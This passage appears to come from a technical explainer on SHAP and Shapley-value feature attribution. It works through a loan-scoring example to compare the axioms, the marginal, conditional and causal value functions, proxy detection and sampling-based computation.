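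The remaining property, consistency, concerns two models. If a feature's contribution in the second model is at least as large as in the first, no matter which other features are known, then its attribution in the second model must not be smaller. Suppose the lender raised the deduction for high debt from 20 points to 30. Debt would then contribute −15 to Ana's score in every order, and an explanation that made its attribution less negative would violate consistency.

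*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example of a method that breaks this rule. Model A predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average predicted risk is 20 for Model A and 25 for Model B. The method, named after Ando Saabas, follows a patient down the decision tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature just checked.

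Model A's tree checks fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, the average prediction rises from 20 to 40 and then to 80, so the Saabas method gives 20 to fever and 40 to cough. Model B's tree checks cough first. The average rises from 25 to 50 and then to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough therefore gets a smaller attribution in Model B, even though its effect is larger there. SHAP gives fever 30 in both models, and gives cough 30 in Model A and 35 in Model B. The fault mattered in practice because, as *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) reports, XGBoost used the Saabas method for single predictions at the time.

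### Why only one division is left

Shapley stated his fairness conditions for the players in a game as three axioms, according to the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Later authors usually split the first into two, efficiency and the null player (or dummy) axiom. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total. Under the null player axiom, a player who never changes what any group can win gets nothing. Under symmetry, two players who make the same difference to every group of others get equal shares. Under additivity, a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in each game.

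Sarpong and Commey sketch why these four axioms force a single answer. Any value function is a sum of blocks, one for each group of features. A block adds a fixed amount only once all the features in its group are known. Ana's case needs four blocks: −10 for income, −10 for job, −10 for debt, and +5 for income and job together. The last block adds back 5 because the first two both deduct the same 5 bonus points. Within each block, features outside the group get nothing, by the null player axiom, and those inside get equal shares, by symmetry and efficiency. By additivity, each feature's total is the sum of its shares across the blocks, so income gets −10 + 2.5 = −7.5.

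*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) derives the Shapley value from efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity, without the additivity or null player axioms. Lundberg and Lee call monotonicity "consistency" and cite the 1985 journal version of Young's result.

Ana's numbers also follow from Young's axioms. If a feature makes the same contributions in two models, consistency applies in both directions, so its attribution must be the same in both. A feature that never contributes anything must therefore get what it would get in a model with a constant output, which is 0 by symmetry and efficiency. In a model where debt contributes −10 and the other two features contribute nothing, debt gets the whole −10. It must also get −10 in the lender's model, because its contributions are the same there. That leaves −15 for income and job, which are interchangeable in Ana's case,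 so each gets −7.5.

| Condition on the attributions | Shapley (1953) | Young | Lundberg and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| They sum to the prediction minus the baseline | axiom | axiom | local accuracy |
| Interchangeable features get equal amounts | axiom | axiom | left out as redundant |
| A feature that never contributes gets 0 | axiom | follows | follows |
| Adding two value functions adds the attributions | axiom | follows | follows |
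| Larger contributions never mean a smaller attribution | follows | axiom | consistency |
| A feature absent from the case gets 0 | – | – | missingness |

The SHAP paper's Theorem 1 states that only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. It leaves out symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee believed they had shown to be redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) disproved this with a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They used one fixed order of the features for every case and every model, and took each feature's step in that order as its attribution. The steps always sum to the right total, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contributions grow. With the order income, job, debt, Ana's attributions would be −10, −5 and −10, which satisfy all three properties but are not the Shapley values.

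The theorem holds once symmetry is included as a condition, but Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still states the theorem without it. The counterexample also shows that the Saabas method is inconsistent because the tree determines the order of the features, and the two trees in the fever example have different orders. Lundberg and colleagues give the usual explanation, that the method considers only a single order, but a single order is consistent if it never changes.

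### What the uniqueness depends on

The theorem assumes that the explanation is additive and that someone has already chosen a value function. Lundberg and Lee make this explicit by limiting the result to a given mapping from switches to model inputs. Once we have all eight averages, the axioms determine how to divide the change from 45 to 20, but they do not require us to use averages over all applicants.

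We could instead compare Ana with one approved applicant who also has high debt, and replace each unknown fact about Ana with that applicant's value. The baseline is then 60, and the same formula gives −20 to income, −20 to job and 0 to debt. These are also Shapley values and satisfy every axiom. Researchers have applied the formula to so many different value functions that Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason for choosing any one of the resulting methods.

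The attributions also depend on which features are listed. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model with a redundant feature, one that always has the same value as another. Suppose the lender's file contains both monthly and annual income, so that knowing either reveals the other. The lender has no new information about Ana, and her score is still 20, but the attributions change. Job came before the single income entry in half of the orders, but it comes before both entries in only a third, so its attribution shrinks from −7.5 to −6.67. The two income entries get −4.17 each.

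A further restriction is that the attributions may depend only on the values of v, where each feature is either known or unknown. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks and other smooth models, also uses the points in between. It moves all the features gradually from a reference input to the actual one and adds up the effect of each along the way. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on the model (x₁ + x₂)³, with a reference of 0 for both features and actual values of 5 and 1. The output is 216. The Shapley formula attributes 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂, while Integrated Gradients attributes 180 and 36. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, and the lists differ by a single item.

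### Whether the axioms suit explanations

An axiom that is fair to players dividing their winnings may have little to do with explaining a prediction. Efficiency has the simplest defence. Sundararajan and Najmi regard it as part of the task, since the aim is to account for the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline. Kumar and colleagues question whether that difference is worth explaining, citing research that finds people explain an event by contrasting it with something else that could have happened. SHAP contrasts the prediction with the average prediction, which may not be a possible outcome. No applicant in the lender's table scores 45, so "Why 20 rather than 45?" is an odd question for Ana to ask. *The Explanation Game* (2019) proposes a partial remedy, which is to compare the case with actual reference cases chosen for the purpose. Efficiency still holds, but somebody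 has to decide which cases to use.

The null player axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the value function, which seems reasonable. The dispute is about features that change it only in some situations. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be non-zero for features that are irrelevant to a prediction and zero for relevant ones. Here, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction.

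One such case in the loan decision is an applicant with a high income and no steady job. The output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The missing job guarantees refusal by itself, so income is logically irrelevant. But SHAP gives income +0.125 and job −0.375, which brings the average of 0.25 down to 0. Income gets a positive value because a high income raises the chance of approval when the lender doesn't know about the job. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that some sets of features should not count in an explanation, although all sets count in a game, and it calls the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed.

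The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion is broader than the examples support. Logical relevance concerns which facts guarantee the refusal, while Shapley values measure how each fact changes an expectation. Attributions will therefore mislead someone who uses them to find out which facts were enough for the refusal, but not someone who wants to know how the lender's expectation moved.

Symmetry requires an explanation to ignore everything about two features except their effect on the value function. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to Shapley-like measures, calls this "feature blindness". It is a drawback when we know that one feature causes another. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops symmetry and averages only over orders that fit what we know, such as those in which causes come before their effects. If Ana's income is low because she has no steady job, only the three orders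 with job before income remain. Job then gets −10, income −5 and debt −10. The total is still −25, but more of it goes to the cause. Kumar and colleagues consider it a serious limitation that the numbers now depend heavily on how much causal knowledge the analyst puts in.

They object mainly to the additivity axiom. They doubt that adding two games together means much, and they quote Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" in their game theory textbook. Without additivity, other divisions can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. One of them gives nothing to features that never contribute and splits the total equally among the rest, so each of Ana's features would get −8.33.

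This objection has good replies. Adding models together is common in machine learning. For example, a random forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, and additivity means that its attributions are the average of the trees' attributions. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough for the axioms to hold for games built by adding and subtracting parts of the game in question, where each part is what remains when some players are left out. The strongest reply is that Young's proof doesn't assume additivity, and his monotonicity axiom excludes the equal-split rule. Under that rule, if the lender doubled the deduction for debt, Ana's income attribution would change from −8.33 to −11.67, even though the effect of income had stayed the same.

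Kumar and colleagues give another example that these replies do not address. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each with an average of 0. If their values are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets ½. The expected product is 0 unless both values are known, so the features are interchangeable in the value function and symmetry requires an equal split. Rejecting additivity would not change this result. Avoiding it would require giving up symmetry or using more information than the value function contains.

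They also doubt that an average over every possible contrast is a sensible summary, because people select the contrasts that matter to them. Their example is a beetle whose wings grow long in certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to name the temperature as the cause, since the wings would not have grown without it, while either mutation would have been enough without the other. If a beetle has both mutations and we treat an unknown factor as absent, the Shapley formula gives ⅔ to the temperature and ⅙ to each mutation. The necessary cause gets the largest share, but a reader could not tell from the ⅔ that it was necessary.

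### The weights that turn LIME into SHAP

The Shapley formula looks nothing like a regression. Yet Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if it has no penalty for complexity and gives each pattern of switches the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / (C(M, k)·k·(M − k)).

Here k is the number of switches that are on, and C(M, k) is the number of patterns with k switches on. They call this weighting the Shapley kernel. While preparing their paper, they discovered that a similar result had appeared in econometrics in 1988.

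When k is 0 or M, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. The regression must therefore fit those two patterns exactly. For Ana, this sets the intercept at 45 and makes the three attributions sum to −25. With three features, the other six patterns all have the same weight, 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = ⅓.

| Known facts | Average score | Weight | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45 | exact | 45 |
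| income | 35 | ⅓ | 37.5 |
| job | 35 | ⅓ | 37.5 |
| debt | 35 | ⅓ | 35 |
| income, job | 30 | ⅓ | 30 |
| income, debt | 25 | ⅓ | 27.5 |
| job, debt | 25 | ⅓ | 27.5 |
| all | 20 | exact | 20 |

To find the best fit, let a be the income attribution. When the lender knows only income, the score has changed by −10 and the fitted change is a, so the error is a + 10. When it knows only job and debt, the score has changed by −20. The three attributions must sum to −25, so the fitted change is −25 − a and the error is −5 − a. Only these two errors need to involve a, and the sum of their squares, (a + 10)² + (a + 5)², is smallest at a = −7.5. The same steps give −7.5 for job and −10 for debt, where both debt errors are zero. The three attributions sum to −25, as required.

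The equal-weight regression of the previous section gave Ana the same three attributions as the Shapley kernel but missed each of the eight averages by 1.25. The Shapley kernel fits the two extremes exactly and misses four of the patterns in between by 2.5. The attributions can differ in models where three or more features interact. Equal weights lead to the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, which averages a feature's contributions with the same weight for every set S. For example, a model might return 1 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise, with unknown features treated as absent. The Banzhaf value then gives each feature ¼, which leaves a quarter of the output unexplained, while the Shapley value gives each ⅓.

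Any fixed weighted average of a feature's contributions satisfies additivity and the null player axiom, as *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) explains. Symmetry requires the weights to depend only on the size of S, and efficiency then determines their values. The result is the Shapley value.

The kernel becomes very uneven with more features. For ten features, a pattern with one switch on has 70 times the weight of a pattern with five on. Because the kernel is symmetric, a pattern with nine on has the same weight as a pattern with one on. SHAP's regression is therefore not local in LIME's sense, since cases where the lender knows almost nothing about Ana count as much as cases where it knows almost everything.

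The weights alone also don't turn LIME's output into the usual SHAP values. If switching a fact off replaces Ana's value with the opposite one, as in LIME's treatment of categories, regression with the Shapley kernel gives −20 for each feature from a baseline of 80. KernelSHAP combines the kernel with SHAP's treatment of unknown features, and fits the regression to a sample of patterns when there are too many to run.

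### The early comparisons with human intuition

The 2017 paper also compared SHAP with people's explanations of simple models, on the premise that a good explanation should agree with one from a person who understands the model. Participants in both tests came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one test, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between a patient's fever and cough. The score was 5 for either symptom alone, 2 for both, and 0 for neither. In the other test, 52 people read about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved on a set of questions. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, and participants divided the resulting $5 among them.

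For each test, Lundberg and Lee compared the most common human answer with each method's output. They reported that the human answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. If an absent symptom or man counts as zero, the Shapley formula gives 1 to each symptom, and $3, $2 and $0 to the three men. The second man gets $2 because he would have earned $4 for the group if he had come before the first.

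In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the tree for Model A, which predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough. They asked the participants to divide the 60-point rise above the average risk between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. Fewer people gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

These results are weaker support for the Shapley formula than they may seem. The equal-split rule also gives 1 and 1 for the sickness score and 30 and 30 for the tree, so only the story of the three men distinguishes it from SHAP. There, equal splitting would give the first two men $2.50 each. All the participants had to divide a total among the inputs, so nobody could answer that the symptoms mattered only in combination. People may also agree with a division of credit without being able to use it. Kumar and colleagues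 cite a 2019 experiment by Weerts and others that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a model's predictions were correct.

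## What it means for a feature to be unknown

The loan formula always needs three inputs, so a value function has to supply stand-ins for the facts the lender doesn't know. In Ana's SHAP explanation, the stand-ins were values from all applicants, regardless of what the lender already knew about her. The Shapley formula also works with any other rule for choosing stand-ins.

### Three value functions

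Let x be the case, S the set of known features and S̄ the set of unknown ones. The simplest rule takes every unknown value from one chosen case r, the reference:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_S̄)

The model gets Ana's values for the known features and the reference applicant's values for the unknown ones. The earlier comparison of Ana with one approved applicant used this rule.

The marginal value function replaces the single reference with a population:

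v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]

X_S̄ stands for the unknown features of an applicant drawn at random from the reference population, and E for the average over all such draws. The unknown values all come from the same applicant, so they are consistent with each other, but they may not be consistent with what the lender knows about Ana. Under Sundararajan and Najmi's definition, this version averages the single-reference attributions, using each draw as the reference.

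The conditional value function averages only over applicants who share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The vertical bar means "given that". If the lender knows only Ana's income, v(S) is the average score of low-income applicants.

The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent. Low-income applicants then have the same mix of jobs and debts as everyone else, so drawing the stand-ins from them or from all applicants makes no difference. The features are independent in the lender's population because all eight combinations are equally common. Sarpong and Commey write that the two versions agree only under independence, which is slightly too strong. An applicant's height and shoe size are related, but adding them to the file would not make the two versions differ if the model ignored them and neither measurement was related to income, job or debt.

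### A postcode that the model ignores

Suppose the lender's file also includes a postcode, coded as 1 for a wealthy area and 0 for a poor one. In this population the postcode always matches income, so Ana's is 0. The loan formula doesn't use the postcode.

With the marginal value function, learning the postcode never changes the expected score, because an unknown income still comes from the whole population. Ana's attributions are −7.5 for income, 0 for postcode, −7.5 for job and −10 for debt.

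With the conditional value function, learning the postcode reveals her income, so the expected score drops from 45 to 35, just as it would if the lender had seen the income itself. Whichever of the two is learned second adds nothing. They therefore share the credit as monthly and annual income did in the earlier example, although this time the formula uses only one of the pair. Income and postcode get −4.17 each, job gets −6.67 and debt gets −10.

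Each set of attributions, added to the baseline of 45, gives Ana's score of 20. A reader would conclude from the first set that Ana's address made no difference, but from the second that it counted as much as her income.

### Comparing Ana with approved applicants

The reference population matters too, even when the features are independent. Suppose the lender uses only approved applicants, who all have a high income and a steady job. Half have high debt and score 60, and the other half don't and score 80, so the baseline is 70.

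Ana's score is 50 points below that. If the lender learns of her low income first, the formula combines it with a steady job, and the expected score falls by 30, with 10 for the income and 20 for the lost bonus. If the lender already knows she has no steady job, the bonus is already lost, and her low income lowers the score by only 10. Income gets the average of these two changes, −20, and job gets −20 in the same way. Debt gets −10, because half the approved applicants also have high debt.

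| Reference population | Baseline | Income | Job | Debt | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −10 | 20 |
| Approved applicants | 70 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 20 |

Debt was the largest push and is now the smallest. Losing the bonus accounts for little of Ana's distance from the average applicant, who has only a one-in-four chance of it, but for much more of her distance from the approved applicants, who all have it. Which comparison a refusal notice should use is partly a legal question. If the software uses only a sample of the reference population, the attributions also vary somewhat from sample to sample.

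The conditional value function also has a limit when it averages over the approved applicants. None of them has a low income, so once the lender learns Ana's income, there is nobody left to average over. The marginal function avoids this problem because it averages over all the approved applicants, whether or not they resemble her.

### What SHAP defines and what the software computes

Lundberg and Lee (2017) define SHAP values with the conditional value function. They then approximate it by assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal one. A further optional step assumes that the model is linear and replaces each unknown feature with its average. KernelSHAP as published therefore uses the marginal function to calculate values that are defined with the conditional one. In the postcode case, it gives the postcode 0, while the definition gives −4.17.

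Later authors disagreed about whether the definition or the calculation needed correcting. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, kept the definition, improved the calculation, and released an R package, shapr, that estimates the conditional version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the calculation was right and the definition was wrong.

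SHAP's method for tree models was originally something between the conditional and marginal versions. It did not use background data, and Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that it implicitly assumed "the distribution generated by the tree". By November 2019, according to a footnote in Janzing and colleagues' paper, the package's TreeExplainer had changed to the marginal version. In releases up to 2025, KernelExplainer uses the marginal version, and so does TreeExplainer if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, TreeExplainer uses the older method, which weights each branch of a tree by the number of training cases that followed it. Two analysts using TreeExplainer on the same prediction can therefore get different attributions if only one of them supplies background data.

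### The causal case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues start by distinguishing a person's real features from the numbers that go into the algorithm. Ana's real income may well affect where she lives, but if a clerk changes the income field on her form, the postcode field stays the same. The algorithm computes its output from the fields, so the fields cause the output, regardless of the causal relationships in the real world.

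They then use a distinction from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Observing that an applicant has a low income changes what we expect about the postcode. Setting the income field to "low" does not. Pearl writes the second as do(X = x). If we set the fields in S and leave the others alone, the others keep their usual joint distribution, and the expected output is

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)],

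where Y is the output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Getting there required no knowledge of how income, jobs and addresses affect one another, which is a large practical advantage. It is also why many papers call marginal values "interventional" and conditional values "observational".

Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, even though the Shapley value satisfies the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function. The lender's formula doesn't use the postcode, but knowing the postcode changes the conditional value function, so the postcode is not a null player. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same point and ask for a stronger condition called Dummy, which gives zero credit to any feature the model doesn't use and which marginal values satisfy.

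Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models. In one, they repeatedly picked four features at random from a dataset of smartphone movement recordings and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. They compared both kinds of Shapley value with wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's weight times its value's distance from the average. The marginal values were closer, but they could differ from that formula only through sampling error, because the formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model.

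Aas and colleagues' simulations have the opposite bias, because they treated the conditional Shapley values as the truth and measured each method's error against them. With a linear model and three normally distributed features, the original KernelSHAP did worse than every alternative once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. This is good evidence that KernelSHAP approximates the 2017 definition poorly when features are related, but neither set of experiments could have shown whether that definition is the right one.

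### Applicants who cannot exist

The main objection to marginal values is that they depend on how the model treats impossible inputs. In the postcode case, the calculation combines Ana's low income with wealthy postcodes, although no such applicant exists. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a handwritten digit. To treat some pixels as unknown, the marginal method replaces them with pixels from other digits, and the results don't look like digits. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. The same objection applies to LIME's samples.

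Suppose the loan formula also deducted 40 points from anyone with a low income and a wealthy postcode. No applicant has both, so every score stays the same. But when the lender knows only Ana's income, half the stand-in postcodes are wealthy, and the deduction lowers her expected score by 20 points. Learning her real postcode restores those 20 points. Averaged over the orders, the attribution for income goes from −7.5 to −17.5, and the attribution for postcode goes from 0 to +10. Ana's poor postcode now appears to have helped her because of a rule that affects nobody. The conditional attributions don't change.

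Frye and colleagues tested how often this kind of error occurs on 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each, where the right answer is known. In 99% of the cases, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. They trained a model that detected these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to the first five features. Marginal values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values had far fewer errors. The failures occur because mixing values from two cases breaks the agreement between features and so creates new outliers.

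This test suits conditional values well because it defines an outlier as a case whose features don't fit together, and because the researchers designed the data and could therefore calculate the conditional distributions exactly. It still shows that marginal attributions can point to the wrong features when a model is meant to recognise unusual combinations, as in fraud detection.

Defenders of marginal values could reply that the 40-point rule is in the formula, and that anyone who submitted such a form would trigger it. An engineer looking for bugs should know about the rule, but an attribution that depends on it is less useful to Ana, who could never have triggered it.

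### The difficulty of conditioning

Conditional values avoid impossible inputs, but they require estimating how the unknown features are distributed among people who share the known ones. A lender with three yes-or-no features can do this by counting matching applicants, but if a known feature is exact income, there may be no other applicant who earns the same amount.

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when the calculation uses the training data as it stands and every value in a case is unique, learning any one feature leaves only that case. The first feature in each order then gets the whole difference from the average, and the rest get nothing. Averaging over the orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Ana's would be −8.33 each. Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten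 features, but the conditional method gave non-zero attributions to the seven the model ignored. Counting patients with similar values as matches reduces the sensitivity to unique values, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no principled way to decide that.

Aas and colleagues propose several estimates. One assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, for which the conditional distribution has a known formula. Another keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the multivariate normal only to model the dependence between features. A third weights the people in the training data by how similar they are to the case on the known features. This third estimate works well when few features are known but is less accurate than the others when more are known, so Aas and colleagues also combine the methods.

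The similarity weights share a problem with LIME, because somebody must choose their width. If the width is small, the estimate relies on a few close matches and is erratic, and if it is very large, everybody counts equally and the method becomes marginal KernelSHAP again. Frye and colleagues instead train a neural network, either to generate plausible values for the unknown features or to predict the value function directly. This can handle images, but the network has to be accurate before anyone can trust the explanation of the original model.

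### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general. Marginal values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses. Conditional values are true to the data because they spread credit over features that carry the same information. (Lundberg is one of the paper's authors.)

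As an example of the first, they trained a logistic regression on loan records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then set up to ten of them to the population average, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This is nearly guaranteed in a linear model, since setting a feature to its average removes exactly its marginal attribution. The experiment shows what marginal values measure, but it doesn't test them against an independent standard. A real applicant also couldn't change most features at will.

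Their second example used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one feature from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. The model was only a means of finding the 40 genes. Ranking the genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of similar ones.

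An elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over similar features, did about as well with marginal values as the original model did with conditional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than to change how it is explained.

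Frye and colleagues provide some theoretical support for the phrase "true to the data". If a model predicts the true probabilities perfectly, its conditional value function for a set of features equals the best possible prediction from those features alone. Using data from a survey of drug use, they trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional values of a model trained on all ten.

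Under this distinction, marginal values suit someone in Ana's position, because she wants to know how the lender's formula treated her, and the formula did not use her postcode. But the choice is less clear-cut than Chen and colleagues' phrase suggests. The marginal attributions of −17.5 and +10 were also true to a model, but they reflected its behaviour on inputs that no applicant has.

### Adding causes to the calculation

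Both versions leave out how the features affect one another in the world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) include these effects in *Causal Shapley Values*. Like Janzing and colleagues, they use Pearl's do-operator, but they apply it to the real features instead of the model's inputs. Setting one feature then also changes the features it causes, but no others.

In one example, the season affects the temperature, the temperature affects bicycle rentals, and a model predicts rentals from temperature alone. Two days, one in autumn and one in winter, are both 13 degrees, which is cold for autumn and warm for winter. The marginal values are the same for both days. They include only direct effects, so the season's value is zero. Causal values also include the season's indirect effect through the temperature.

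Conditional values also credit the season, but for the wrong reason, since they depend only on the association between season and temperature. If the model used the season to predict hotel bookings and ignored the temperature, conditional values would credit the temperature, but causal values would not, because a warm day doesn't change the season.

For Ana's postcode, the causal attributions depend on whether postcode affects income. If income determines where people live, changing the postcode doesn't change income, so the causal attributions equal the marginal ones. If growing up in a poor area determines income, changing the postcode also changes income, and the causal attributions equal the conditional ones. Asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before effects, give two other sets of attributions.

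| Method | Income | Postcode | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −7.5 | 0 | −7.5 |
| Conditional | −4.17 | −4.17 | −6.67 |
| Causal, if income determines postcode | −7.5 | 0 | −7.5 |
| Causal, if postcode determines income | −4.17 | −4.17 | −6.67 |
| Asymmetric, if income determines postcode | −8.33 | 0 | −6.67 |
| Asymmetric, if postcode determines income | 0 | −8.33 | −6.67 |

Debt is −10 in every row.

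In the fifth row, including the postcode moves 0.83 points from job to income, even though the model ignores the postcode and the postcode affects nothing. This happens because requiring income to come before postcode also puts income before job in two-thirds of the remaining orders, and whichever of income and job comes first gets the larger step. Heskes and colleagues give a starker example, in which a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is on. When the output is 1, each feature gets ¼. If we declare that the first feature precedes the second, though neither affects the other, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½.

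*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit more finely. Its method, DAG-SHAP, uses a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop, and treats each arrow as a separate player in the game. Suppose one feature affects the output both directly and through a second feature. Asymmetric methods always place the first feature before the second, so they never measure its direct effect with the second already known. The symmetric causal version does, but it also sets the second feature in isolation from its cause, which Sun and colleagues consider incoherent. In DAG-SHAP, the two arrows into the output can come in either order, while the arrow between the features keeps its place in the causal order.

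DAG-SHAP is reportedly the only method that satisfies four properties. Attributions must reflect causal effects, sum to the right total, include a feature's joint effects with its descendants, and credit each feature only with its own influence. Like the earlier uniqueness results, this should persuade only someone who already accepts the properties to use the method. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also holds that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

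All of these methods need someone to supply the causal structure. Heskes and colleagues reduce the burden by accepting a partial ordering of the features, in which some groups come before others and the relations within a group remain unspecified. The ordering is obvious for a bicycle rental model, but for a loan model, an attribution would depend on whether poor areas cause low incomes or the reverse, and the lender would choose which to assume. Marginal values require no such assumption, so the applicant would at least not have to dispute it.

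### Proxies for protected traits

A lender can leave ethnicity out of its model and still use a feature that is correlated with it. Whether an explanation reveals this depends heavily on the value function.

Suppose Ana's file lists her ethnic group instead of her postcode, and that everybody in one group has a low income while nobody outside it does. Approval requires a high income, so the lender refuses the entire group. Marginal SHAP gives group membership an attribution of 0 for every applicant. This is accurate, because the formula doesn't use group membership, but an auditor who looked only at this number would miss that the lender refuses everybody in the group.

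A zero attribution can also result from deliberate concealment. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as one of the inputs. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered model made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but its overall marginal attribution for sex was zero because it used other features that carried the same information. The conditional attributions were similar for the two models.

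Conditional values do reveal proxies, even for a trait that isn't in the model. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health data from 25,535 people and left out body mass index. When they included it in the explanation anyway, it received credit because it is related to waist size and other features that the model did use. They suggest looking for excluded sensitive traits this way, but add that a simple correlation analysis could also find them.

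However, a non-zero conditional value is weak evidence of wrongdoing. In the loan example, group membership gets −4.17, and it would get the same value if the lender used ethnicity directly and ignored income, because the scores would be identical. An auditor cannot tell from this value whether the lender discriminated directly, used a proxy, or applied an income requirement that a court might accept. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor may conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature when it does not, which is the opposite of the mistake that Frye and colleagues' zero could lead to.

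Another approach looks for the protected trait in the pattern of all the attributions. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023; also part of Ferrara's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*) trains a second classifier to guess each person's trait from the explanation of their prediction. If the guesses beat chance, the model treats the groups differently. This can expose a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, leaving approval rates equal. The researchers tested the method with both value functions. Their paper cites Aas and Frye for the interventional version, although both argued for the conditional one, which shows how confusing the labels have become.

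In the loan example, this classifier would identify the group without error from the income attribution alone, which is negative for every member and positive for everyone else. It would also do so with marginal values, even though the trait's own marginal attribution is zero. Ferrara counts indirect dependence on a trait as unequal treatment, so the result would violate that definition of equal treatment. A lender would answer that it had only asked about income, and we can't determine whether that answer is good enough by choosing a value function.

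## How SHAP values are computed and how much they vary

Ana's SHAP values required only eight average scores, one for each set of facts the lender might know. But n features have 2ⁿ such sets, which is 1,024 for ten features and over a billion for thirty. With the marginal value function, each set needs one model call per reference applicant, so explaining one prediction with ten features and 100 reference applicants takes 102,400 calls. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), explaining 9,000 predictions of this size took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

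To save time, software can sample some of the sets or use what it knows about the model's structure.

### Sampling orders and patterns

Permutation sampling draws random orders of the features and averages each feature's steps. In Ana's case, a random order is equally likely to give income −10 or −5. The average of 100 orders is typically within about 0.25 of the correct −7.5, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. Each order's steps sum to −25, so the estimate always adds up to Ana's score, and checking the sum can't detect errors in the individual attributions.

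Following each order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. Income comes before job in one order and after it in the other, so income gets −10 once and −5 once, and the average is exactly −7.5. A pair of reversed orders gives the exact value for any model whose interactions involve only two features at a time.

KernelSHAP samples patterns of features switched on or off, instead of orders in which to add features, and fits its regression to those patterns. The estimates approach the exact SHAP values as the sample approaches all 2ⁿ patterns.

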